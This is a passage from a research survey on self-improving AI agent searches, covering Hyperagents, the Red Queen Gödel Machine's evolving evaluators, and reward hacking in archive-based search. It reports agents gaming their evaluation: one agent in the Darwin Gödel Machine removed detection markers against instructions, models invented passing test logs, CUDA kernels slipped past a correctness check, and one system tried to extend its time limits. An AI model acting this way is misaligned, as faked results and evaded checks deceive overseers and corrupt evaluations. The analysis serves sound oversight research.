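Improved scaffolds often carry over to newer models. Yan and colleagues tested PCE's best Polyglot agent with seven models that the search had not used, and it beat the starting agent with all seven, by an average of 25.7 points. With Claude Haiku 5.5, the score rose from 66.7 to 100 percent, although the test used the same 60 tasks as the search. Liu and colleagues evolved an agent with a Qwen model, and it raised DeepSeek-V4-Pro's score on SWE-bench from 45.0 to 75.0 percent.

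These gains are measured from very basic starting agents. DeepSeek-V4-Pro did much worse with the starting scaffold than the smaller Qwen model, which scored 68.3 percent, so the scaffold may have suited DeepSeek badly. A better test is whether an elaborate scaffold beats a simple one that works well. *Beyond the Model* (2026) compares human-designed scaffolds with the minimal mini-SWE-agent and finds that their advantage over it generally shrinks as models improve. OpenCode, a full-featured coding agent, led by about 6 points with Qwen3-Max but by 2.67 with Qwen3.7-Max.

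*LongHarness Bench* (2026) finds a similar pattern on tasks with very long inputs. Without a scaffold, Qwen3.8-27B scored zero and GPT-5.6-sol scored 60 percent. The best scaffold for each model added 38.5 points and 8 points, respectively. But GPT-5.6-sol could gain at most 40 points. It gained 20 percent of that maximum, slightly more than the 17 percent of its own maximum that the much weaker Gemini 3.8 Flash gained. Scaffolds can also lower accuracy, and OpenCode reduced GPT-5.6-sol's on one type of task from 44 percent to zero.

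*Harness Leverage Across Model Size* (2026) compares five scaffolds on small models and finds that the trend also depends on which baseline is used and whether the tasks are still hard for the largest model.

Some searches still find large gains with recent models. In *Self-Harness* (2026), agents that edited their own scaffolds improved on both sets of tasks in all nine combinations of model and benchmark. GLM-5's score on AppWorld rose from 44.4 to 85.0 percent. However, the rule for accepting an edit checked both sets for declines, so the second set isn't a fully held-out test.

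A model can also be too weak for a better scaffold to help. Zhou (2026), in *Hierarchical Self-Improvement*, had DeepSeek-V4-Flash rewrite its own scaffold for text-based games. Scores rose by 15 to 39 points on four games of moderate difficulty but did not improve on NetHack, which was beyond the model's ability. Zhou switched off the model's reasoning during play to isolate the scaffold's effect. The gains might be smaller with reasoning on, because the model could work out some of the same strategies itself.

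## Hyperagents and the Red Queen Gödel Machine: changing the improver and the evaluator

Most of the self-improving systems described so far do not change the procedure that decides what to improve or the evaluator that scores the result. Two systems from 2026 each change one of these. Hyperagents can rewrite the procedure that produces improvements, and the Red Queen Gödel Machine replaces its evaluators as the search goes on.

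### Self-improvement outside coding

The Darwin Gödel Machine assumes that agents that are better at coding are also better at editing agents. This assumption fails for tasks like reviewing papers, because a better reviewer isn't necessarily a better programmer. Selecting agents for review accuracy therefore no longer selects for the ability to improve agents. The system's fixed diagnosis step is also specific to coding.

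Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, address this by combining a task agent and a meta agent in one program. The meta agent can modify the whole program, including itself. If a meta agent adds a memory of earlier edits, for example, its descendants inherit that memory and can use it when they make their own edits. (Jenny Zhang, the first author, also led the work on the Darwin Gödel Machine.)

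The starting program is minimal. Its task agent makes a single call to a language model. Its meta agent has a shell, a file editor and a one-sentence instruction to modify any part of the code. No separate model diagnoses failures, so the meta agent must look through earlier results and decide what to change.

The search chooses parents with the Darwin Gödel Machine's formula, but sets the midpoint of the score factor to the average of the three best scores so far instead of fixing it at 0.5. The following comparisons assume agents with equal numbers of children. With the fixed midpoint, an agent that scores 0.3 is 6.6 times as likely to become a parent as one that scores 0.1, but an agent that scores 0.8 is only 1.3 times as likely as one that scores 0.6. With the moving midpoint, an agent whose score equals that average is always about four times as likely to become a parent as one that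 scores 0.2 lower.

### Results over five runs

In the main experiment, each search ran for 100 iterations on two tasks at once. In paper review, the agent reads a machine-learning paper and predicts whether a leading conference accepted it. In reward design, it writes a reward function used to train a simulated four-legged robot. During the search, the robot had to walk forward, but in the held-out test it had to raise its body as high as possible.

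Zhang and colleagues ran every version five times. These are the median held-out scores, with 95 percent confidence intervals:

| Version | Paper review | Robot reward design |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 (0.590–0.750) | 0.372 (0.355–0.436) |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, customised by hand | 0.590 (0.570–0.650) | 0.348 (0.305–0.385) |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, original | 0.0 (0.0–0.510) | 0.0 (0.0–0.090) |
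| Fixed meta agent | 0.0 (0.0–0.130) | 0.213 (0.180–0.348) |
| No archive (latest-only) | 0.0 (0.0–0.560) | 0.116 (0.0–0.348) |

The rise from 0.0 to 0.710 in paper review overstates how much the agent's judgment of papers improved, because the starting agent scored zero only for giving its answers in the wrong format. About half the papers had been accepted, so an agent that guessed at random in the right format would score about 0.5. The hand-written reviewer from The AI Scientist-v2 scored 0.630, which is within the hyperagents' interval.

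The gain in reward design is numerically small, but it reflects a change in the robot's behaviour. A robot rewarded only for height learns to stand as tall as it can, which scores 0.348. To score higher, it has to jump, which requires lowering its body first. The hyperagents' reward functions nearly always led to jumping, while those from the customised Darwin Gödel Machine often led to standing tall.

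The hyperagents' lead over the customised Darwin Gödel Machine was not statistically significant on either task. Their lead over the other three versions was significant, but five runs provide limited evidence. In an exact two-sided version of the test that Zhang and colleagues used, even five wins out of five give a p-value of 0.0625, above the usual 0.05 threshold. The hyperagents' clearest benefit is that nobody had to rewrite the diagnosis step for each new task.

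The no-archive version, like the Darwin Gödel Machine's latest-only control, removes selection by score as well as the archive, so it provides little evidence about the effect of branching from weaker agents. Its median score in paper review was 0.0, so at least three of the five runs produced no useful reviewer, although the top of the interval shows that one run reached 0.560. The comparison therefore depends heavily on how many runs overcame the formatting problem.

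On Polyglot, hyperagents did slightly worse than the Darwin Gödel Machine. Their score rose from 0.140 to 0.340 (0.300–0.380) on the search tasks and from 0.084 to 0.267 (0.231–0.280) on the full benchmark. The Darwin Gödel Machine had reached 0.380 and 0.307, respectively. A general instruction to change anything thus did nearly as well as a diagnosis step handwritten for coding.

A 100-iteration run on the two non-coding tasks used about 84 million tokens, 33 million of them for self-modification. The comparisons control for the number of iterations but not for compute, and an evolved agent may make more model calls per iteration than a simple one.

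The meta agents also built tools for managing the search itself, including code that recorded scores across generations and notes on which changes had helped. One meta agent added a check for lopsided predictions, which flagged a reviewer that accepted 99 percent of papers and was right only 49 percent of the time. A correction raised accuracy to 63 percent.

### Measuring the ability to improve

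To test whether such tools are useful elsewhere, Zhang and colleagues define a measure called improvement@k, or imp@k. A meta agent M starts from a task agent A and produces k new agents, working from A and its descendants. Then

imp@k = (test score of the best new agent) − (test score of A),

where validation scores determine which new agent counts as the best. M stays the same throughout, so the measure captures how well it improves other agents, not how well it improves itself.

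They took hyperagents from the earlier runs and gave them an unfamiliar task, grading solutions to Olympiad-level maths problems. From each run they picked the agent with the highest growth score,

G = average over descendants of (descendant's score − agent's score) · 0.6^d,

where d is the number of edits between the two. Suppose an agent has a child that scores 0.10 higher than it does, and two grandchildren that score 0.15 and 0.20 higher. Its growth score is (0.06 + 0.054 + 0.072)/3 = 0.062. Like the Huxley-Gödel Machine's clade scores, this judges an agent by its descendants, but it measures their improvement instead of their success rate.

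With k = 50, the transferred meta agent accounted for almost all of the benefit:

| Part carried over from earlier runs | Median imp@50 (95 percent interval) |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.0 (0.0–0.130) |
| Task agent only | 0.100 (0.0–0.560) |
| Meta agent only | 0.620 (0.550–0.660) |
| Both | 0.630 (0.540–0.630) |

Agents from the customised Darwin Gödel Machine had a median of 0.0 (0.0–0.010), so what they had learned on the earlier tasks didn't help them build a grader.

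These results are good evidence that a meta agent can learn something reusable, but what it learns may be fairly basic. The starting grader again scored zero because of its output format. One run that carried over only the task agent improved by 0.56, which suggests that a simple grader scores not far below 0.6 once its format is right. Imp@50 may therefore mostly measure whether the meta agent could get a grader working within 50 attempts.

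A longer experiment supports this reading. After 200 iterations in which the meta agents could also change, searches that started from transferred hyperagents reached 0.640 (0.550–0.720), and searches that started from scratch reached 0.610 (0.510–0.680). The searches from scratch had nearly made up the transferred agents' head start, and the remaining difference was not significant.

Improving a grader that already works is a harder test. Zhang and colleagues gave a transferred meta agent ProofAutoGrader, a published grader, to improve. The grader's accuracy rose from 0.670 to 0.700 on 100 held-out tasks, and from 0.561 to 0.601 on the full benchmark, which includes the tasks used in the search. The improved grader was better at recognising partly correct solutions, which ProofAutoGrader often marked as completely right or completely wrong. Zhang and colleagues compared it with the original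 grader, but not with a version improved by an inexperienced meta agent.

### Letting agents choose the parents

In a preliminary experiment, Zhang and colleagues also let hyperagents edit the rule for choosing parents. The search began with random selection, and at each step the newest agent's version of the rule applied. They ran each version five times and averaged the held-out scores for paper review and reward design:

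| Rule for choosing parents | Average score (95 percent interval) |
|---|---|
| Random | 0.428 (0.407–0.432) |
| Editable, random at first | 0.491 (0.387–0.512) |
| Hand-designed | 0.532 (0.384–0.586) |

None of the differences was significant. In every run, the agents soon invented rules that add a bonus to an agent's score if it has rarely been used as a parent, similar to the formula in Monte Carlo tree search. Some rules also increased exploration when scores stopped changing. The rules became more complicated over time but did not outperform the hand-designed one.

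Comparing random selection from the archive with latest-only search tests the archive more cleanly than the paper's own control does, because neither method uses scores to choose parents. Latest-only search had medians of 0.0 and 0.116 on the two tasks, an average of about 0.06, while random selection from the archive reached 0.428. If the two experiments are comparable, keeping old agents helped a great deal. I suspect it helped mainly because a bad edit can't spoil the rest of the run when the search can return to earlier agents. Greedy search offers the same protection, so the improvement isn't evidence for stepping stones.

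### How the Red Queen Gödel Machine works

Hyperagents stopped improving within a few hundred iterations, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that the fixed tasks and evaluation may be part of the reason. A fixed evaluator is a particular problem when it is a language model, because a search can reach the point where the model accepts every submission. This happened in a control run in *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026). By the end, a fixed reviewer accepted all 75 validation papers an agent had written, so its decisions no longer distinguished better writers from worse ones.

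The Red Queen Gödel Machine lets evaluators evolve alongside the agents they judge. It is named after the Red Queen hypothesis in biology, which holds that species must keep adapting because the species around them do too. The University of Cambridge announced the work in July 2026 and described the results as preliminary (*The Red Queen hypothesis*, 2026).

Each entry in the archive is a program that contains a task agent, an evaluator and a meta agent that can edit all three. In the coding version, these are a coder, a code reviewer and the meta agent. At any time, one reviewer from the archive judges the work of every coder. The search repeats the following steps:

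1. **Search:** Until the next checkpoint, the current reviewer stays the same. The search creates and tests agents much as the Huxley-Gödel Machine does, using clade scores to choose parents.
2. **Comparison:** At the checkpoint, the search compares the current reviewer with others in the archive. It scores them on an anchor, a fixed set of examples with known answers.
3. **Replacement:** If another reviewer does better, it takes over.
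4. **Erasure:** The search deletes every score that the old reviewer gave and recalculates the clade scores. Scores that didn't depend on the reviewer, such as test results, remain.

The comparison uses a cautious estimate of each reviewer's accuracy, the 5th percentile of a beta distribution with parameters 1 + S and 1 + F, where S and F are the reviewer's numbers of right and wrong answers. A challenger with 8 right answers out of 10 gets 0.53, and a current reviewer with 35 out of 50 gets 0.58. The current reviewer stays, even though its raw accuracy is lower, because 10 answers are weaker evidence than 50.

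Each time the search replaces a reviewer, it has to score old work again. To limit this rescoring, the checkpoints come after 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on evaluations. This keeps the total number of redone scores to at most twice the evaluation budget, whereas with evenly spaced checkpoints the total would grow with the square of the budget.

A new reviewer has little influence unless the old scores are erased. In a control that kept them, the ranking of agents barely changed after the reviewer was replaced, with a rank correlation of at least 0.90. In their own plain-language account, *who evaluates the evaluator*, Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) describe erasure as the step that turned out to matter most.

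### What anchors the evaluators

The anchor is different for each type of work:

| Task agent | Evaluator | Known answers in the anchor |
|---|---|---|
| Coder (DeepSWE) | Code reviewer | Whether a patch passed the benchmark's tests |
| Coder (Polyglot) | Code reviewer | Human decisions on proposed code changes |
| Paper writer | Paper reviewer | Conference acceptance decisions |
| Maths prover | Proof grader | Human grades |

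Only the DeepSWE reviewers are checked against real test results. DeepSWE is a benchmark of 113 long software-engineering tasks. For each task, Iacob and colleagues took one patch that had passed the tests and one that had failed, both from real attempts by AI models. They chose failing patches that were nearly correct and passed 91 percent of the individual tests on average. The reviewer sees the task and the patch but not the tests.

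In both coding versions, the coders' test results still count, and the reviewer adds a second opinion that takes less compute than a full coding attempt. Papers and proofs have no such tests, so only the evaluator's judgement guides the task agent.

A reviewer gains nothing from being lenient, because its score depends on the anchor and not on how well the coders do. This removes the most obvious incentive for reviewers and coders to drift together. Fu and colleagues avoid this drift in SIFT by keeping their judge fixed, but a fixed judge may no longer be able to tell agents apart as they improve.

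### Scores and costs

The baseline is hyperagents with the Huxley-Gödel Machine's search and a fixed evaluator. The main held-out results are:

| Measure | Fixed evaluator | Red Queen Gödel Machine |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE, low reasoning effort | 75.0% | 82.1% |
| DeepSWE, high reasoning effort | 82.1% | 85.7% |
| Polyglot | 69.9% | 71.7% |
| Papers accepted by AI reviewers | 21.8% | 38.8% |
| Average proof score (out of 7) | 3.73 | 4.33 |

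The coding differences are only one to three tasks. The held-out part of DeepSWE has 28 tasks, so 82.1 percent is 23 tasks and 75.0 percent is 21. At high effort the lead is one task, and on Polyglot it is three out of 166. GPT-6 Astra, the model inside the DeepSWE agents, scored 68.8 percent at low effort and 83.0 percent at high effort with a minimal scaffold. Both evolved scaffolds therefore helped most when the model reasoned less.

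The paper-writing result is larger. With a similar amount of search, the co-evolved writer's acceptance rate was 1.78 times the baseline's. One of the four AI reviewers had evolved in the same search as the writer, but the ratio is still about 1.6 when that reviewer is excluded. However, the writers started from the titles and abstracts of existing papers, and no human reviewed the finished papers. The higher acceptance rate shows that the papers were more convincing to language models, but it doesn't show that the research was better.

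The best prover needed about four times as many search tokens as the baseline prover (88.0 million against 21.5 million). With more similar token counts, the two had the same average score. A hand-built system that reached gold-medal level at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad averaged 4.07 and earned full marks on 55.0 percent of gradings, compared with 48.3 percent for the best co-evolved prover.

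Evidence on the search's efficiency is mixed. Iacob and colleagues reported in July that it used 1.35 to 1.72 times fewer tokens than the best earlier method on Polyglot. On DeepSWE, it used 587 million tokens to produce its best coder, while the baseline used 429 million. In a separate paper-review experiment, having a cheaper model do the reviewing while GPT-5.5 continued to propose the edits cut the search cost by a factor of about 13 with little loss of accuracy. The team hasn't tested this approach on coding or proofs.

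### Whether the reviewers helped the coders

The DeepSWE logs give reason to doubt that better reviewing led to better coding. The search had replaced its reviewer only three times by the time it produced the best coder. The first three reviewers it promoted accepted 40 of the 41 failing patches they judged, so they gave the search almost no information about which patches were wrong.

Only the last reviewer clearly distinguished good patches from bad ones. On 337 patches that an earlier reviewer also judged, it accepted 19 percent of the failing patches, while the earlier reviewers accepted 85 percent. It also accepted far fewer of the passing patches, 47 percent compared with their 89 percent. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on passing and on failing patches, was 0.64, compared with 0.52 for the earlier reviewers and 0.50 for guessing.

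This reviewer may have helped to pick the best coder from the archive, but it arrived too late to guide the search towards that coder. Work on the reviewer may also have improved the coder through shared code. The first edit in the winning lineage gave the reviewer a more careful procedure and the coder a checklist of task requirements. Of the edits that changed code, 83 percent affected shared code or both roles. The two-task lead may also be due to chance.

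The proof experiments include a more direct control, in which the prover and grader could both change but the grader that scored the search stayed fixed. The full system's prover averaged 3.60 out of 7 (95 percent interval 2.55–4.67), compared with 3.05 (2.11–4.04) for the control's. The full system's grader agreed with human grades 67.3 percent of the time, compared with 65.7 percent for the control's. Both differences favour replacing the evaluator, but the intervals overlap too much for either to be convincing.

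### Can the evaluator drift with the agents?

An evaluator could become less accurate on the anchor, or it could stay accurate there but become less reliable on the work the agents now produce. The system guards well against the first problem. If the search could measure accuracy on the anchor exactly, no replacement would lower it. In practice, each estimate may be off by up to η, so a replacement could lower accuracy by up to 2η.

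This protection is weaker when the search adds a further goal. Iacob and colleagues did this because the baseline's reviewer accepted AI-written papers at 1.42 to 1.91 times the rate of human ones. After each replacement, they collected the AI-written papers that the old reviewer had accepted and rewarded new reviewers for rejecting them. The score became

Q = p₊/2 + p₋/4 + r/4,

where p₊ and p₋ are the reviewer's accuracies on accepted and rejected papers in the anchor, and r is the share of the collected papers that it rejects. A reviewer can now win with lower accuracy on the anchor. For example, losing 10 points on good human papers costs 0.05, and rejecting 20 points more of the collected papers makes up for it.

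The set of collected papers also changes at each replacement. Iacob and colleagues prove that

Q_new(new reviewer) ≥ Q_old(old reviewer) − 2η − δ,

where δ is the largest change in any reviewer's score caused by the new set. Since r makes up a quarter of the score, δ can be as high as 0.25, and losses could add up over several replacements. The theorem thus limits drift but doesn't rule out a lot of it.

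In the actual run, accuracy on held-out human papers fell from 84 to 80 percent after the change. The new reviewer accepted 32 percent of human papers and 29 to 31 percent of those by the co-evolved writers. Iacob and colleagues describe this as equally strict treatment, but similar acceptance rates are fair only if the two groups of papers are equally good, which nobody measured. The reviewer was also too harsh on the human papers, since conferences had accepted half of them.

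The proof results are the best place to check whether an evaluator favours its own agents while staying accurate on the anchor. Three graders scored the same 20 proofs from each prover. For the baseline prover, the hand-built prover and a less specialised co-evolved prover, the graders agreed on how many proofs deserved full marks. For the best co-evolved prover, the grader that had evolved with it gave full marks to 12 proofs, while the other two gave full marks to 8 and 9. Without the co-evolved grader, this prover's average score falls from 4.33 to 4.03, just below the hand-built prover's 4.08.

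The prover may have adapted to its grader's preferences, which would produce this pattern. The co-evolved grader could also be right, since it agreed with human grades more often than the other two did, and one of its later edits led it to credit terse or unusual proofs. With only 20 problems, the difference could also be due to chance. Human grades for these proofs would settle which explanation is correct.

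Fixed examples can't fully solve this problem. *Who Drifted* (2026) proposes regularly testing an AI judge on the same human-labelled items. Because the items never change, any lasting shift in their scores must come from the judge. The test would also detect a company's unannounced update to the underlying model. Such an update would violate the Red Queen Gödel Machine's assumption that its evaluator stays the same between checkpoints. But the test can only detect changes that affect items like those in the set.

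The labels also have to be correct. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) reports that a single corrupted label led a prompt optimiser to delete correct compliance rules to match that label. Conference decisions are much noisier than test results, so a reviewer anchored to them may learn the conferences' biases along with their standards.

Adding the agents' recent work to the anchor, with new labels, would help show whether an evaluator still judges that work accurately. This would take little extra effort in coding, because the tests already label every patch. The DeepSWE search produced the test results needed to detect that its early reviewers were accepting nearly everything. For papers and proofs, people would have to judge new work throughout the search.

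## When archived variants game their evaluation

A variant games its evaluation when it raises its score without doing what the score is supposed to measure, which can happen even when the evaluator's rules are fixed. Some researchers call this reward hacking or objective hacking. It is a particular problem for archive-based search because scores determine which variants become parents, so a variant that gets around the evaluator can pass its method on to many descendants.

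### Invented tool use in the Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang and colleagues documented a clear case in a side experiment. When its input became very long, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes wrote out a command and its result as plain text instead of running the command. In one example, it invented a run of six tests that all passed in 0.001 seconds, then explained why such a short time was expected.

According to Sakana AI, these invented logs stayed in the agent's context, so the agent later treated its code as having passed the tests. Sakana AI counts this as reward hacking. However, a fake log doesn't by itself raise an agent's score on SWE-bench, because the benchmark runs its own hidden tests. I would call it a reliability problem that a search might be able to fix.

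Zhang and colleagues ran the Darwin Gödel Machine for 150 iterations. They tested each agent on three SWE-bench tasks, scored each task from 0 to 2, and averaged the scores. An agent earned one point if its log contained no invented tool use, and a second if it also used tools in every call to the model.

The agent's code added special markers to its record of every real tool call so that researchers could detect invented tool use. A model that imitates earlier tool calls tends to copy the markers too, so a detector looked for markers in the model's own text.

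Agent 96 had the second-highest score, 1.67. If each point was all or nothing, it got full marks on two tasks and one point on the third. Its ancestors had improved the logging of tool calls and then tried several remedies, such as deleting reports of tool use from the output when no tool had run. Deleting them may also hide the fault from the detector, but it keeps false results out of the agent's context, where they do harm. Zhang and colleagues regard agent 96 as a partial solution that did not game the score.

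Agent 114 reached a perfect score of 2.0 after only two modifications. The second replaced the markers with a different record format, although the agents had instructions not to change them. The model could still invent tool use, but it no longer had markers to copy, so the detector found nothing.

It is hard to tell whether the agent did this to fool the detector. In a code comment, the agent described the change as using a "structured format instead of text markers", which could be ordinary tidying, and it could not see the checking code. But Zhang and colleagues found that agents gamed the evaluation more often when they could see that code, so at least some of the gaming was probably aimed at the detector. The search would treat both cases alike, since an accidental exploit raises the score as much as a deliberate one.

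In the main coding experiments, Zhang and colleagues found no sign of hard-coded answers. One likely reason for the difference is that SWE-bench runs its tests on the agent's finished work, while the detector relied on logs written by code that the agent could edit.

### Time limits and fake speedups

An automated system can also try to remove a constraint instead of raising its score, as The AI Scientist did in 2024 when it tried to extend its time limits. Such an edit could carry over to the next experiment on the same idea, but in the reported runs it could not spread to experiments on other ideas, because the archive of ideas contained no experiment code.

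A more consequential case involved another Sakana AI system, described in *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025). The system translates operations from PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, into CUDA kernels, which are small programs that run on Nvidia's graphics processors. It then searches for faster versions of those kernels. An evaluator compares each kernel's output with PyTorch's and measures its speed.

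When the system tries to improve a kernel, it shows the language model up to five earlier kernels that passed the correctness check, ordered from slowest to fastest. For a new task, it can also retrieve fast kernels for related tasks from an "innovation archive", which the paper describes as a store of stepping stones.

The paper is dated 20 February 2025. Within four days, Sakana AI admitted a problem after outside analysts failed to confirm the speedups, according to the technology site Hackster in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025). The search had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code that let some kernels avoid the correctness check. A kernel that doesn't have to produce the right answer can skip much of the work and appear extremely fast.

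The company's statement said this had happened "in a number of cases", and the revised paper says "in a small percentage of cases". It credits a Twitter user who tested the kernels with helping identify the problem, and says the team has since made the evaluation more robust.

Even a few such kernels could affect later attempts. A kernel that skips the work looks like the fastest correct one, so it would come last in the ordered list, where the best example goes. Retrieval could then carry it to other tasks. It is unclear whether this happened. The team also released more than 17,000 kernels that its evaluation had marked as correct, partly as training data for other models, so an undetected exploit could spread beyond the search.

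The company's later work shows more clearly how much loopholes can inflate results. In *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025) ran a newer version of the system on 200 tasks from KernelBench, the benchmark used in the February paper. The average speedup was 3.13 times, but it fell to 1.49 times when they left out tasks with known flaws. Some kernels had fake speedups of 50 to 120 times.

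Averages are sensitive to results like these. On 200 tasks, three or four fake 100-fold speedups would be enough to raise the average speedup from 1.49 to 3.13 times. A median is much less sensitive, so the February paper's median speedup of 1.34 times over all 250 tasks is probably more reliable than its individual claims of 50 times or more. The revised version still includes those claims.

Many of the loopholes were in the tasks. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, had already found problems in about 40 KernelBench tasks. In some, the output hardly changed when the inputs did, so a kernel could pass by returning a fixed answer. In others, the correct outputs were so small that rounding errors could dominate them, and a wrong answer might fall within the allowed error.

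Some of the kernels that exploited flawed tasks may have given correct answers. If part of a computation never affects the output, leaving it out is a valid optimisation of that task. The speedup still isn't useful, because a realistic workload wouldn't contain the unnecessary step.

Lange and colleagues built a benchmark, robust-kbench, that tests kernels with several kinds of input and starting values. The best speedups on it were about 2.5x and came in the forward pass, when a network computes its output. The search still tuned some kernels too closely to the test conditions. Kernels for two simple operations lost performance on input sizes that the search had not used, but a kernel for part of a larger image-recognition network kept its advantage.

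### Loopholes in mathematical verifiers

Gaming also occurs in mathematics, though the field seems less vulnerable because a program can often check an answer exactly. When a full check is impossible or would take too much computation, the program uses an approximation instead. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* describes a "cheating phenomenon" in which AlphaEvolve exploited loopholes in such approximations instead of finding real solutions.

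Some loopholes arose because a condition was checked only at selected points. For example, if a function has to be positive everywhere but the verifier tests it at 1,000 points, a program can gain by producing a function that dips below zero between them. Other loopholes came from unreliable answers from cheap language models.

An invalid solution could be especially harmful when AlphaEvolve evolves search programs that build on the best construction so far. If the verifier accepts an invalid construction with an impossibly good score, every later program starts from it, and no valid construction can replace it. The database may still contain many different programs, but they would all be trying to improve the same invalid construction.

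In one case, the evaluator accidentally revealed information. Bérczi used AlphaEvolve on an open problem in algebraic geometry (*Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic*, 2026). Shapes defined by equations can have singular points, such as places where a curve crosses itself. Mathematicians try to remove them with a series of transformations called blow-ups. To prove that the series ends, they look for a ranking function, a measure of the remaining complexity that keeps falling and cannot fall forever.

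AlphaEvolve wrote candidate ranking functions, and a simulator checked whether their values fell as required. In the first few runs, some functions used signals that tracked time, such as the number of components that earlier blow-ups had added to the shape. That number rises as the process goes on, so a function that subtracts it can fall steadily without measuring the singularity. Bérczi then restricted the functions to a fixed set of inputs and tested that identical inputs gave identical outputs.

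A perfect score could still be misleading without any exploit. One later function met the requirements on all 71 test singularities, but Bérczi then found a counterexample to a conjecture based on it. The test set had been too small to reveal the function's weakness. The next benchmark had 100 cases, including the counterexamples, and the search found a new function that passed them all. A score alone doesn't show whether a function used a loophole or the test set was too small.

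### More steps, more false gains

*Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* (2026) measures how common false gains are when agents repeatedly revise code, across three leading models and thousands of runs. The agents could see their results on a public set of tasks but not on a hidden set meant to reflect the real goal. The public score improved but the hidden score did not in 73.8 percent of the optimisations on KernelBench and 46.8 percent on ALE-Bench, a benchmark for designing algorithms.

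The definition of a false gain also covers ordinary overfitting, and an agent can have one simply because it happens to suit the public tasks. These figures therefore don't mean that agents exploited a loophole in most runs.

The trend over time is more informative for archive-based search. The share of false gains rose from 26.4 percent after 10 steps to 57.8 percent after 100. The winner's curse could explain part of the rise, but a longer search also has more chances to find an exploit. If each attempt has a 1 percent chance of finding one, the chance of finding at least one is 55 percent after 80 attempts and 78 percent after 150.

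Newer models may also find exploits more often because they look for them. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (September 2026) describes many cases from this year that look deliberate and premeditated, and notes that exploits are becoming more complex. A multi-step exploit could be harder to spot in a child agent's code than agent 114's missing markers.

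### How an archive can spread an exploit

The Darwin Gödel Machine's selection formula provides an estimate of how quickly an exploit would spread. In a hypothetical archive of two agents without children, an honest agent scores 0.5, and a gamed agent scores 0.95 because of an exploit in its code. The formula gives them weights of 0.5 and 0.989, so the search picks the gamed agent 66 percent of the time.

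The formula's penalty for having working children applies only to the parent. If the children inherit the exploit, each one enters the archive with the full weight of 0.989:

| Situation | Weight of gamed agents | Weight of honest agents | Chance of picking a gamed agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| No children yet | 0.989 | 0.5 | 66% |
| Gamed agent has one child with the exploit | 1.484 | 0.5 | 75% |
| Gamed agent has nine children with the exploit | 9.000 | 0.5 | 95% |
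| Same, but the honest agent has three children that score 0.5 | 9.000 | 1.625 | 85% |
| Gamed agent has nine children without the exploit that score 0.5 | 0.099 | 5.000 | 2% |

The last row shows the penalty working as intended when children don't inherit the exploit, since the search almost stops using the gamed agent after it has nine children. When children do inherit the exploit, each new child adds 0.989 to the family's weight and lowers its parent's weight by at most half that amount, so the family's weight keeps growing.

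A child agent starts as a copy of its parent, so it inherits any exploit in the parent's code unless an edit removes it. The tendency to invent test results comes from the frozen model, so every agent may have it from the start, and selection can only favour agents whose code limits the damage.

An exploit spreads more slowly when the archive already holds many honest agents. If the agent with the exploit appears among 20 honest agents that score 0.4 and have no children, the search picks it only 16 percent of the time at first. Once it has nine children that also use the exploit, the search picks it or one of them 63 percent of the time. An exploit can also give an agent an advantage without producing a suspiciously high score. Raising a score from 0.40 to 0.50 nearly doubles the agent's selection weight, and such a gain would look like ordinary progress.

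The Darwin Gödel Machine never selects agents with a perfect score as parents, presumably because they have no failures left to diagnose. This rule would exclude an agent whose exploit earns a perfect score, but not one whose exploit earns 0.95. Zhang and colleagues don't explain how the rule applied to the tool-use experiment, where the maximum score was 2, so it is unclear whether agent 114 could have become a parent.

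Other selection rules could make an exploit spread faster. The Huxley-Gödel Machine does not penalize agents for having many children, and high-scoring descendants raise the estimate for their ancestor. If the two agents in the example had each attempted 60 tasks, the Huxley-Gödel Machine would almost never pick the honest one. Systems that share records between lineages, such as Group-Evolving Agents, could also spread an exploit beyond the lineage where it began.

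### Whether honest branches survive

Greedy search would be more vulnerable in this example, because it would branch only from the gamed agent until another agent scored higher. If an edit removed the exploit by chance, the child's score would fall back to 0.5, just as if the edit had failed. The search would never branch from that child, so the exploit would persist.

The archive search would store that repaired child and could use it as a parent. It would also pick the original honest agent about once in 19 draws, even after the gamed agent has nine children with the exploit. Keeping lower scorers is useful here because the honest agents may already be better than the gamed one despite their lower scores, whereas the usual argument is that lower scorers can be stepping stones to better agents.

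Latest-only search ignores scores, so a variant gains no advantage by exploiting its evaluation. But if an exploit appears, all later variants may inherit it, and the search has no earlier version to return to.

An archive offers this protection only if its storage rule keeps the honest variants. In MAP-Elites, a gamed design replaces an honest one in the same cell. FunSearch's resets could do more damage, because every four hours they refill the worse half of the islands with programs from the better half. If one island has a gamed program with the top score, the number of islands with the exploit would double on average at each reset until about half of them had it. With ten islands, the exploit would typically spread to all of them within a day, and the resets would delete the honest programs.

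Honest branches also don't protect the final result. A search that reports its highest scorer will report the agent that gamed the evaluation, however many honest ones remain in the archive. Once someone discovers the exploit, though, the search can continue from the honest branches instead of starting again. People discovered Agent 114's trick because they could trace and read the change that removed the markers.

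## Overseeing a search that stores and reuses its own variants

The archive lets reviewers trace a fault, but it also keeps faulty variants for the search to build on, so a fault that reviewers miss can end up in many agents. Developers therefore combine code review with other safeguards, starting with limits on what the agents can change.

### What the agents can edit

An agent that edits its own code can delete any safeguard written there. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) describes a system that keeps every safeguard in parts the agent can't modify, including a fixed interface for running tasks and a check that rejects edits outside the scaffold.

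The systems covered earlier draw this boundary in different places:

| System | What agents can change | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Meta Agent Search | Code of the task agents | Meta agent, evaluator, model |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The agent's own tools, prompts and workflow | Diagnosis step, parent selection, storage rule, evaluator, model |
| Hyperagents | Task agent and meta agent, including memory, logging, error handling and number of model calls | Evaluator, task data, model, number of iterations, and (in the main experiments) parent selection |

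The Red Queen Gödel Machine goes further and lets evaluators change, but checks them against fixed examples.

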